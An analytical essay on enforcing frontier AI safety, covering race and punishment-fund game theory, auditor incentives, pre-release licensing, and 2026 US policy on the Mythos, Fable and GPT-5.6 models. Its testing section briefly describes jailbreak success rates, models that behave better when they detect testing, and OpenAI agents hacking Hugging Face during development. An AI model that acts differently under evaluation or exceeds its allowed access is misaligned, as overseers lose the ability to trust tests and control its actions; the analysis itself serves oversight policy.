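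Using language models instead of people in these games would be cheaper, but the models respond differently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares the two. Peer punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions.

There is some evidence that behaviour in laboratory bribery experiments carries over to real life. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, 2026) describes research in Burkina Faso and Canada in which changes to a bribery experiment had largely similar effects inside and outside the laboratory. In Mozambique, local leaders' choices in a corruption game gave some indication of whether they misused real funds. But individual findings can be fragile. A 2026 attempt to repeat a different bribery experiment failed, according to FORRT's *On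 the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game*, an entry in an online record of replications.

The students in Kiel took home almost €69 on average for about an hour and a half, enough for most of them to care about. A more important difference than the size of the stakes is that students spend their own winnings and answer to nobody, while a chief executive spends shareholders' money and may lose the job if a rival gets ahead. The executive might calculate more carefully than a student who hopes that everyone will play fair, or might be even less willing to accept a burden that competitors can avoid.

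The players in the fund experiments also had the same amount of money and the same vote. None of them could hide a missing contribution, challenge a fine in court or lobby the experimenters for weaker rules. A large company can try all three, so the near-perfect compliance in Vienna and Kiel is probably the best a real fund could achieve.

Unlike states, the students could not refuse to pay a fine, because the experimenters held everyone's money and deducted the fines from it. A government can do much the same to a company within its borders by seizing assets or stopping sales. No authority has that power over the United States or China, so an international fund would have to rely on its members to penalise a government that stopped paying.

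## Does the theory fit competing AI developers?

The argument for applying pool punishment to frontier AI is that a shared fund for sanctions could stop developers from free-riding on one another's care, and would last if it also penalised those that refused to pay. It takes five assumptions from the game theory:

- Safety is a good that developers share.
- Everyone can see who has paid for enforcement before anyone breaks a rule.
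- Somebody can punish those who have not paid.
- A developer that dislikes the arrangement can stay out.
- Developers copy whatever earns the most.

None of these fits AI perfectly, but not every mismatch is a reason against paying for enforcement in advance. Some make it more important that a government, rather than the industry, collects the money.

### Who bears the loss

Climate change is the usual example of a shared risk. Countries are reluctant to pay for a benefit that all will enjoy, and all suffer if too few pay. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI is different because the winner of an AI race gains a large advantage over the others, and many of the worst risks may fall first on the developer and its immediate users. If they do, a developer has its own reasons to be careful, and the industry needs a punishment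 fund less than the players in a public goods game do.

This is a fair description of a model that deletes a customer's database, but not of one that helps somebody start a pandemic, which would harm the other developers and everyone else. Developers who set up their own fund would base its size on their own potential losses from a disaster, but most of the victims would be outsiders. The fund would therefore be too small even if every developer paid its share, which is a good reason for a government to set the budget.

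### A race between two firms

In a race, the only careful developer also risks more than a lone contributor to a public good, who loses at most the contribution. A developer that tests thoroughly when its rival does not may lose the whole market. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two firms racing to dominate a field through AI.

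In each round, a firm chooses between safe and unsafe development. Safe development costs money and moves the firm forward one step, while unsafe development costs nothing and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The first firm to finish wins a large prize, which firms share if they finish together. A winner that chose unsafe development in every round loses everything with probability *p*.

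Suppose that *s* is 1.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe race would last. Ignoring the small sums that firms earn and spend along the way, a firm's average earnings per round are:

| The firm's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe firms share the prize. If one becomes unsafe, it wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 a round, or 75 after accounting for the risk of disaster. The other firm gets nothing, so it does better by becoming unsafe too, and each firm then gets 37.5 a round.

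The two firms are jointly better off being safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

but imitation leads them to be safe only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The second condition comes from comparing the two strategies against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With *s* at 1.5, the model has three regions:

| Chance of disaster | Better for the two firms together | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
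| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Individual and collective interests conflict only in the middle region, and even there the firms do not always need a threat of punishment to stay safe. At a 70% chance of disaster, a firm that became unsafe while its rival stayed safe would earn 45 instead of 50. It might still become unsafe if it feared its rival would, because a safe firm earns nothing when its rival is unsafe. Above about 67%, then, it might be enough for inspectors to assure each firm that the other is being safe.

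A smaller speed advantage widens the middle region. If *s* is 1.1, the region runs from 9% to 70%, because even a slight lead wins the entire prize in this model.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the firm that caused it. If each disaster also did the public harm worth nine times the prize, unsafe development would be better for society only when the chance of disaster was below about 3%. The firms would behave as before, since they would not bear the extra harm. Their choices would therefore conflict with society's interest whenever that chance was between about 3% and 78%.

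### Sanctions that take away speed

An institution in this model punishes a firm by slowing it down. If it cuts an unsafe firm's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, the firm becomes slower than a safe rival and no longer gains from carelessness. In the middle region, this leaves both firms better off.

But if the chance of disaster is only 10%, two unsafe firms would earn 67.5 each, and a sanction that makes them both safe would cut this to 50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only dangerous races, but it would have to know the chance of disaster and the speed advantage early, when hardly any data exist. The objection is much weaker if a disaster harms outsiders. In the example where the public loses nine times the prize, the blanket sanction is right even at a 10% chance of disaster.

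Competing firms can also punish each other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, suggest that a safe firm might report a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refuse to collaborate with it. This takes effort, so it slows the punisher as well as the rival. Suppose the safe firm moves at a speed of 1 and its rival at 1.5. If punishment slows the safe firm by 0.3 and the rival by 1, their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5, and the safe firm wins. If both lose 1, the safe firm stops while the rival continues at 0.5. Han and colleagues call punishment a double-edged sword, and find that helping safe firms move faster can promote safety without the same risk of over-regulation.

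The 2021 paper's solution is to punish only firms that break a promise to be safe. Before a race, each firm may offer to sign a commitment, which binds them only if both sign. If a signatory breaks its promise, the other firm or an institution slows it down. A firm that openly refuses to sign faces no penalty, but it gains no advantage over a willing firm because the willing firm then races unsafely too.

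At a 50% chance of disaster, two signatories earn 50 each, while a firm that refuses to sign earns 37.5, so signing spreads. At a 10% chance, a firm that refuses earns 67.5 and a signatory earns 50, so firms stop signing. The regulator does not need to know the risk, because firms sign or refuse according to which earns them more. In the version where firms do the punishing, some signatories, called second-order free riders, keep their promises but leave the costly punishment to others.

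This is an ingenious answer to over-regulation, but it still relies on the assumption that firms bear the whole loss. When outsiders bear most of it, firms will refuse to sign in many races that society would want to be safe. The threat that sustains the arrangement is also alarming, because if a rival refused to sign, a careful developer would have to become careless too.

Slowing a firm down has a different effect from fining it. At a 50% chance of disaster, a fine would have to take more than a third of an unsafe firm's expected earnings to make it behave safely when its rival is safe. When its rival is unsafe, the fine would have to take all of those earnings, because a safe firm would earn nothing. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small. An order to stop training an AI system or delay its release is much closer to the sanction in the model. But the model leaves out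 what the enforcing institution costs, so it cannot show who would pay for it.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a similar race. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and told each to act for a company competing with the other's. The main analysis covers 338 people.

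A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned a little more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner that had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

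The table shows how often players chose to be unsafe from the second round on and what each could expect from a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices | Expected points if both are always safe | Expected points if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no significant difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they were unsafe. The researchers later added the 10% group, which was unsafe somewhat more often than the other two.

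The game's rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who chose safely in all nine rounds, a single unsafe choice was enough to win. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Real developers may be similarly tempted to skip one test rather than all of them.

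Players paid more attention to each other. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing to be unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. Differences between pairs may explain some of this increase. In a regression that allowed for such differences, the estimated effect on a player who had just been safe was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is less clear than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. But among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates suggested that those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. The first result was no longer significant when the researchers left each player's opening choice out of the calculation. They had not planned any of these analyses in advance and warn against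 treating the associations as causes.

Still, the results raise a doubt about the race model. In 2020, Han and colleagues found that adding a strategy that copies the rival's previous move made no difference to safety. In the experiment, however, responding to the rival seems to have been important to how people played. If companies react the same way, preventing one firm's first lapse could prevent several others, which would make early inspection more valuable. The experiment cannot test that directly, because nobody could inspect or punish the players, and a setback hurt only the winner.

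### Seeing who has paid, and for what

The punishment-fund model assumes that everyone can see who has paid and that paying guarantees the fund catches every free rider. New York's oversight office will know which developers have paid its charge, but their money might support a good inspector or a useless one.

*Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) models this problem with private auditors. A good auditor spends money on tools and staff and detects an unsafe firm 60% of the time, while a poor auditor never detects one. The government cannot tell the two apart, but AI firms can, and many learn to behave safely only when they have a good auditor.

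In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe firm they catch fails. Firms with a good auditor behave safely, so the good auditor has nobody to catch and ends up with a loss of 1, while the poor one breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, and firms become unsafe again.

Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor in advance and take the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose firms behave safely makes 0.2. A poor auditor loses the payment and makes nothing. This is a strong argument for paying enforcers before anyone breaks a rule, because an enforcer who deters violations well will have few to catch.

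The government cannot leave all the monitoring to auditors, because it must discover the violations they miss. The scheme's benefits are also smaller in a market of about ten AI firms, which is closer to frontier AI than the 50 in the main model. A government might do better to employ a few inspectors directly than to create a market of auditors for so few clients. However, Bova finds that auditors balance safety and over-regulation better than direct regulation does when the government is unsure of the risks.

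### Leaving safety to the next company

A developer can comply with every rule and still leave another company to make its product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

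An example using their equations shows how a weak rule can backfire. Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product earns 4 in revenue, split equally between the two companies, and that adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 1.6, and requires nothing of the developer. The product is already safer than that, but the rule makes it less safe because the developer can now add nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The developer's profit rises to 3.2, and the specialist's falls to 0.64.

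Rules for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 1.2 and the finished product must reach 2.4, safety rises and each company makes 3.36, more than without regulation. Both gain because the rules make each company do more, as the other wanted.

The new laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid this mistake because they apply to the developer. A legislature could still make it by regulating only the uses of AI and setting the standard too low. Collecting money from everyone for a punishment fund is not enough if the rule the fund enforces lets the company best able to prevent harm pass that job to another.

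### Customers who check

Customers can punish an unsafe developer by going elsewhere. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly decide whether to use an AI product and whether to go to the trouble of checking it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer earns 4 a round from a customer over ten rounds, before spending 1 a round on safety. A safe developer therefore earns 3 a round. An unsafe one earns 4 if the customer never checks, but averages only 0.4 if the customer checks and leaves after the first round. Checking therefore makes safety more profitable than neglect. But once all developers are safe, customers can save money by no longer checking, and neglecting safety becomes profitable again. A penalty of more than 1 a round would remove that profit.

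Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI emerges only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and it is still practical for users to check from time to time. If people cannot tell which products are safe, cautious users stay away, and a developer gains no customers by spending more on safety. This is a good reason to publish test results that are easy to read. Such results help less with catastrophic misuse, because a business that buys a model to write invoices has little reason to check whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon.

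### Refusing to pay and leaving the race

Within one country, a compulsory charge with a large enough penalty for refusal can work even though developers cannot opt out. Opting out of AI also differs from opting out of the game, where a non-participant earns a safe income and harms nobody. A developer that leaves New York to avoid the charge can build the same model elsewhere, and a catastrophe could still reach New York. Even a firm that gave up AI entirely could still be harmed by its rivals' mistakes.

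*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. It shows that above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

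Suppose that five equally matched firms compete for a prize of 100, and that there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100 and leaves nobody with the prize. Each firm's expected result is

0.7 × (100/5) − 0.3 × 100 = −16

A firm that drops out while the others continue at the same level of risk has an expected payoff of −30, so it stays in, even though all five would prefer that nobody raced. Unlike players in the punishment-fund game, these firms cannot escape a failing project by dropping out, so a voluntary fund is less likely and the case for compulsion is stronger.

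However, a government cannot compel developers outside its borders. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating investment in AI even though they acknowledge it could cause a global catastrophe, whereas standard investment theory predicts that such uncertainty would make them wait.

In the two-firm race, if a government forces its own developer to be safe while a foreign rival remains unsafe, the rival wins the prize and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. This is a serious objection to one country imposing long delays by itself, but a weaker one to inspections that take little of a developer's time or to a modest charge to pay for them.

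### A few unequal firms

The punishment-fund model has a population of 100, so a new strategy that earns no more than the old one has a one-in-100 chance of taking over by luck. Among five firms, the chance would be one in five. The model's exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a handful of developers would do.

Developers also plan ahead. A company can consider being careless before it sees a rival profit from it, and it can read a new law before deciding whether to obey. This makes a compulsory fund easier to start, but perhaps also easier to undermine, since firms can look for loopholes before they have to pay.

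Differences between developers create another difficulty. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an activity that endangers all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even when some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. By this reasoning, a fund that covers four careful developers but leaves out a fifth, reckless one could achieve very little.

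Economists have not settled whether fewer firms would be safer. In Polborn's 2025 model, extra competitors reduce recklessness. But in Polborn's 2026 model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. This conflict is a reason not to rely on either model to decide a merger.

The 2026 model does suggest why developers might ask for regulation. Each may want to slow down but fear falling behind. If one firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can be better off. Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago Harris's account that developers may support common rules because the rules relieve this pressure, not because they are public-spirited. Such firms might willingly pay for an enforcer if their competitors had to pay too.

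Developers might be right to object to a very large charge. In the same model, when there are only a few competitors, giving each firm more resources can make a catastrophe less likely, because the firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Taking resources away could have the opposite effect. A charge of a few million dollars a year would hardly matter to a company with revenue in the billions, but one large enough to reduce its research budget might cut into safety work.

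## Licensing and review before release

Unlike a charge, a licensing system prevents a developer from earning money from a model until officials approve it. The United States does not formally require a licence to release a model. In the summer of 2026, however, federal officials forced one company's models off the market and delayed another's, which critics on the left and right called licensing in disguise.

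### How refusing permission works as a sanction

To fine a developer, a government must discover a violation, prove it and collect the money. Under a licensing system, the sanction is a bar on releasing the model, which applies from the start until the developer gets the government's approval.

Licensing helps with developers that cannot pay for the harm they might cause. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion of collectable assets would not spend $500 million on a precaution against a $1 trillion catastrophe. If it needed the precaution to get a licence, and the model would earn $2 billion, it would compare the $500 million with the $2 billion instead. Its assets would not affect that comparison, so a start-up that owned almost nothing would have the same incentive.

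Licensing rules also determine whether a developer can release a model when the evidence about its safety is unclear. Suppose that after a month of tests, experts still disagree about whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The model stays unreleased if the developer has to prove that it is safe, but the developer can release it if the government has to prove that it is dangerous. Evidence about frontier models is often unclear, so the burden of proof may matter more than the exact wording of the safety standard.

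The authority still needs a way to stop a developer that releases a model without permission. It would find out about the release, because nobody can hide a product with millions of users, but unlicensed use inside the company would be much easier to conceal. Publishing a model's weights is the hardest case, since nobody can recall the copies. Refusing permission beforehand is the last chance to prevent harm in that case, and later penalties can only deter other developers.

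### Approving a dangerous model and delaying a safe one

A reviewer can make two mistakes, and making fewer of one usually means making more of the other. An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that one model in 500 is dangerous, and that releasing it would do $200 billion of harm. The expected harm from releasing a model without review is then

$200 billion / 500 = $400 million

A 30-day review catches half of the dangerous models, which prevents $200 million of expected harm. But it delays every model, which costs the developer and its customers $5 million a day, or $150 million in total. It also wrongly holds back 5% of safe models for another 90 days, which adds about $22 million on average. The net benefit is only about $28 million per model. The table shows how this result changes with the cost of delay, the length of the review and its accuracy.

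| Length of review | Dangerous models caught | Cost of delay per day | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delaying every model | Cost of wrongly holding safe models | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | $5 million | $200 million | $150 million | $22 million | $28 million |
| 30 days | 50% | $10 million | $200 million | $300 million | $45 million | −$145 million |
| 10 days | 50% | $10 million | $200 million | $100 million | $45 million | $55 million |
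| 30 days | 90% | $10 million | $360 million | $300 million | $45 million | $15 million |

Hiring more and better reviewers could make reviews faster or more accurate, and either improvement might turn a harmful licensing system into a useful one. This is a good reason to fund reviewers before developers submit their models.

The calculation is different for an official who has the test results and must decide whether to hold a particular model for the extra 90 days. At $5 million a day, holding a safe model costs $450 million. If the extra time would be enough to prevent the harm, the official should hold the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 0.2%, which is far less than most people would call proof.

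Officials may not weigh the two errors this way. If they approve a model that helps somebody attack a power grid, everyone will know who approved it, but if they delay a safe model, the customers who would have benefited may never realise it. This tends to make reviewers too cautious, although a government anxious to keep ahead of China might approve models too readily.

### What tests can find

Tests are best at showing that a model can do something. If it breaks into a well-defended practice network, it clearly has that ability. Failure is less informative, because the testers may have given the model poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions, and a customer might get better results from it a month after release.

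Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting round these refusals. Suppose that a fraction *r* of attempts succeed. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a test of 3,000 attempts has a 5% chance of missing the weakness. If one in 100,000 succeeds, the same test has a 97% chance of missing it, yet a million attempts by the public would succeed about ten times. Real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so they would probably succeed more often.

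Other dangers are hard to reproduce in a test. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Customers may connect the model to software the testers never tried, or train it further on their own data. A review just before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face.

Passing a review is weak evidence that a model is safe, though failing one can be strong evidence that it is unsafe. Review is still worthwhile if it catches enough dangerous models, but a pass does not justify ending supervision when the model is released.

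### The American case in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On 5 May, according to the accounting firm EY, the Trump administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

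President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Industry representatives had objected that a longer review period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

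Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

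Officials had 60 days to design this framework. The order made the work subject to available funds and gave developers no rights they could enforce in court. It also stated that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Because the test measures only hacking ability, it would not flag a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at explaining how to make a biological virus.

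On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said the restriction was so complicated to enforce that it had to shut the models down.

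An outside organisation had raised concerns about a jailbreak of Fable. According to Londoño, Anthropic claimed that it had already tested the model with government officials and been assured it was safe, while the government based the controls on verbal evidence. Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get the controls lifted. By 17 July, Fable was available again with tighter safeguards that send more of the work to weaker models. If Anthropic's account is right, pre-release tests failed to find the jailbreak.

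OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The company said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

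Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By September, the big companies had read it while open-source developers had mostly been left out, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and who had access to it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

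The administration has since relied on public promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September that commits them to independent audits and internal controls. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Trump formed a task force in October called the Super Intelligence Force, which told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

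On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord. Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

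### Does this amount to licensing?

The American arrangement meets only part of the definition of licensing. The government showed in June that it could force a model off the market, but no published rule requires developers to ask permission before releasing one. Fable was already public when the Department of Commerce acted, so the export controls worked more like a product recall.

| Question | Typical licence | Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 |
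|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer need permission first? | Yes | No | Not formally, but it delayed the launch at the government's request |
| Could officials stop the model? | Yes, by refusing permission | Yes, through export controls | OpenAI complied, so they did not have to try |
| Who had to make the case? | The applicant | In practice, Anthropic | In practice, OpenAI |
| Was there a public safety standard? | Usually | No | No |
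| How did the restriction end? | Approval or appeal | Private talks | Government clearance |

The order's clause on licensing stops officials from using Section 3 as authority to create a licensing system, but another clause preserves powers that agencies already have, and the Department of Commerce used one of those. The Center for American Progress therefore overstates the conflict when it calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the licensing clause. Whether export law allows the department's controls is a separate issue, and Londoño calls their use questionable.

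The centre's practical point is stronger, since a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might reasonably treat a request as an order. The arrangement is best described as a voluntary review backed by the government's discretionary power to stop models. A developer waiting for clearance may not notice how this differs from licensing until it wants to know what standard to meet, how long the decision will take or how to appeal.

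### Would a developer be punished for staying out?

Developers that decline the review look a little like players who don't pay into a punishment fund. A developer that takes part gives officials access to its model, spends staff time and accepts up to a month of delay. One that declines does none of this but still benefits if the reviews of other models prevent attacks. Penalising it for declining would be a form of second-order punishment.

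Londoño thinks that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, and the Center for American Progress sees the June controls as an implicit threat to every later model. OpenAI's caution two weeks later fits this reading. But there is little evidence that the government punished Anthropic for staying out. The company says it had tested its model with officials, and it could not have refused to join the framework, which was still weeks from completion. The jailbreak concerned the model's safety, not the company's willingness to cooperate.

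The export controls may have had another motive. The Center for American Progress reports that the Department of Defense had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and that the administration was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". If that fight influenced the controls, they were a different kind of retaliation. Clear evidence of second-order punishment would be a case in which a developer declined a review, released a model no riskier than its rivals', and then lost access to the market for declining. Neither Anthropic's case nor OpenAI's meets all of these conditions.

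In the punishment-fund model, paying protects a player from the fine for non-payment. Developers in 2026 have no such assurance. Suppose that a shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion, and that it estimates the chance of one at 20% if it declines the review and 15% if it takes part. Taking part is then worth

(0.20 − 0.15) × $1 billion = $50 million

which is less than the $150 million cost of a 30-day delay at $5 million a day. If taking part reduced the chance to 2%, it would be worth $180 million, and the developer would join. The government could therefore attract more developers without threatening anyone, by promising not to restrict a model it had reviewed unless new evidence appeared.

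The September accord has the opposite problem. Microsoft, which the Center for American Progress lists among the companies developing frontier models, is not one of the six signatories and faces no penalty for that because the accord is voluntary. But a signatory that breaks its promise might face a claim that it misled the public. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check them against what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. A cautious company might therefore decide that not signing is safer.

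### Security, secrecy and political control

In the order, the administration says that it rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but that advanced AI raises security problems which government and industry must handle together. There is a good case for acting early on a model like Mythos, because an attacker who gets it can start looking for weaknesses the same day, while a hospital or water company needs time to find and fix its own. Giving defenders the model first can prevent harm even if the developer later releases it unchanged. The two-error example leaves out this benefit because it treats every day of delay to a safe model as a loss.

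The head start helps most where defenders can fix software within weeks, and much less where old equipment goes years without an update. Even so, the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of explicit authority from Congress.

If the tests were public, developers could train their models to do well on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA. But officials could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for a refusal without revealing the questions. The centre imagines the government giving one political party early access to a new model but not the other, or clearing a company in which the president's family had invested while blocking its competitor. It has no evidence that either has happened, but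 outsiders would find it hard to tell if the rules were secret.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The federation recommends outside assessment by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and published criteria for trusted partners. These centres do not depend on developers' money, which is an advantage over auditors whom developers choose and pay. But they do depend on government money, and the federation wants the Department of Defense to designate them, which might not reassure Anthropic.

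Londoño's main concern is political retaliation. An official who can delay a product can punish a company for its politics, and the danger is greater for AI because models produce speech. The government could press a developer to change its model's output about a political controversy, and a developer waiting for clearance would find it hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release.

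Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, but considers the White House's approach worse in some ways, because a formal agency has to decide on technical grounds, explain its decisions and allow appeals. The comparison is persuasive, but he also believes the real FDA has imposed extra reviews for political reasons, so a statute would reduce that danger rather than remove it. The Argentine bribery experiment gives some support to limiting discretion, since bribery did less damage when officials could not punish people who had contributed in full.

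Cato and the Center for American Progress disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both want Congress to replace the present arrangement. The centre would let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño wants clear criteria that apply only to significant risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he was more favourable to the September accord, calling it in many ways a positive step.

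### What Congress is considering

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill requires a licence to check a model's developer, but not to release a model.

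A new under secretary of commerce would license *independent verification organisations*. Each "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce.

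The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This resembles Bova's proposal to take payment back from auditors who miss violations. The threat of losing a licence should help offset verifiers' temptation to please the developers who pay them, provided somebody else discovers what the verifiers miss.

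The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. The table compares this power with the executive order and a typical licence. The details of the bill come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | Typical licence | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act: verification | FRONTIER Act: emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
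| Trigger | Any release | NSA designates a model and the developer agrees to take part | Size of the developer | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who pays | Often applicants, through fees | Taxpayers, from available funds | Developers, for the verifier | Taxpayers |
| Time limit | Varies | Access for up to 30 days | Continuous assessment | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
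| Burden of proof | Applicant | No rule | Verifier makes its own assessment | Secretary |
| Appeal | Usually to a court | No new rights | Developer can contest a penalty in court | Expedited hearing, then federal court |

Both of the summer's interventions would have fit within the bill's time limits. OpenAI's clearance came 12 days after the limited preview, and Fable was back within 35 days of the export controls. But the bill would have required the secretary to state reasons and conditions for lifting the restriction, and Congress would have received a copy of the order. The emergency power would be the only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so federal officials could not use export controls on those grounds to avoid these safeguards. They might still give a different reason, such as protecting military technology.

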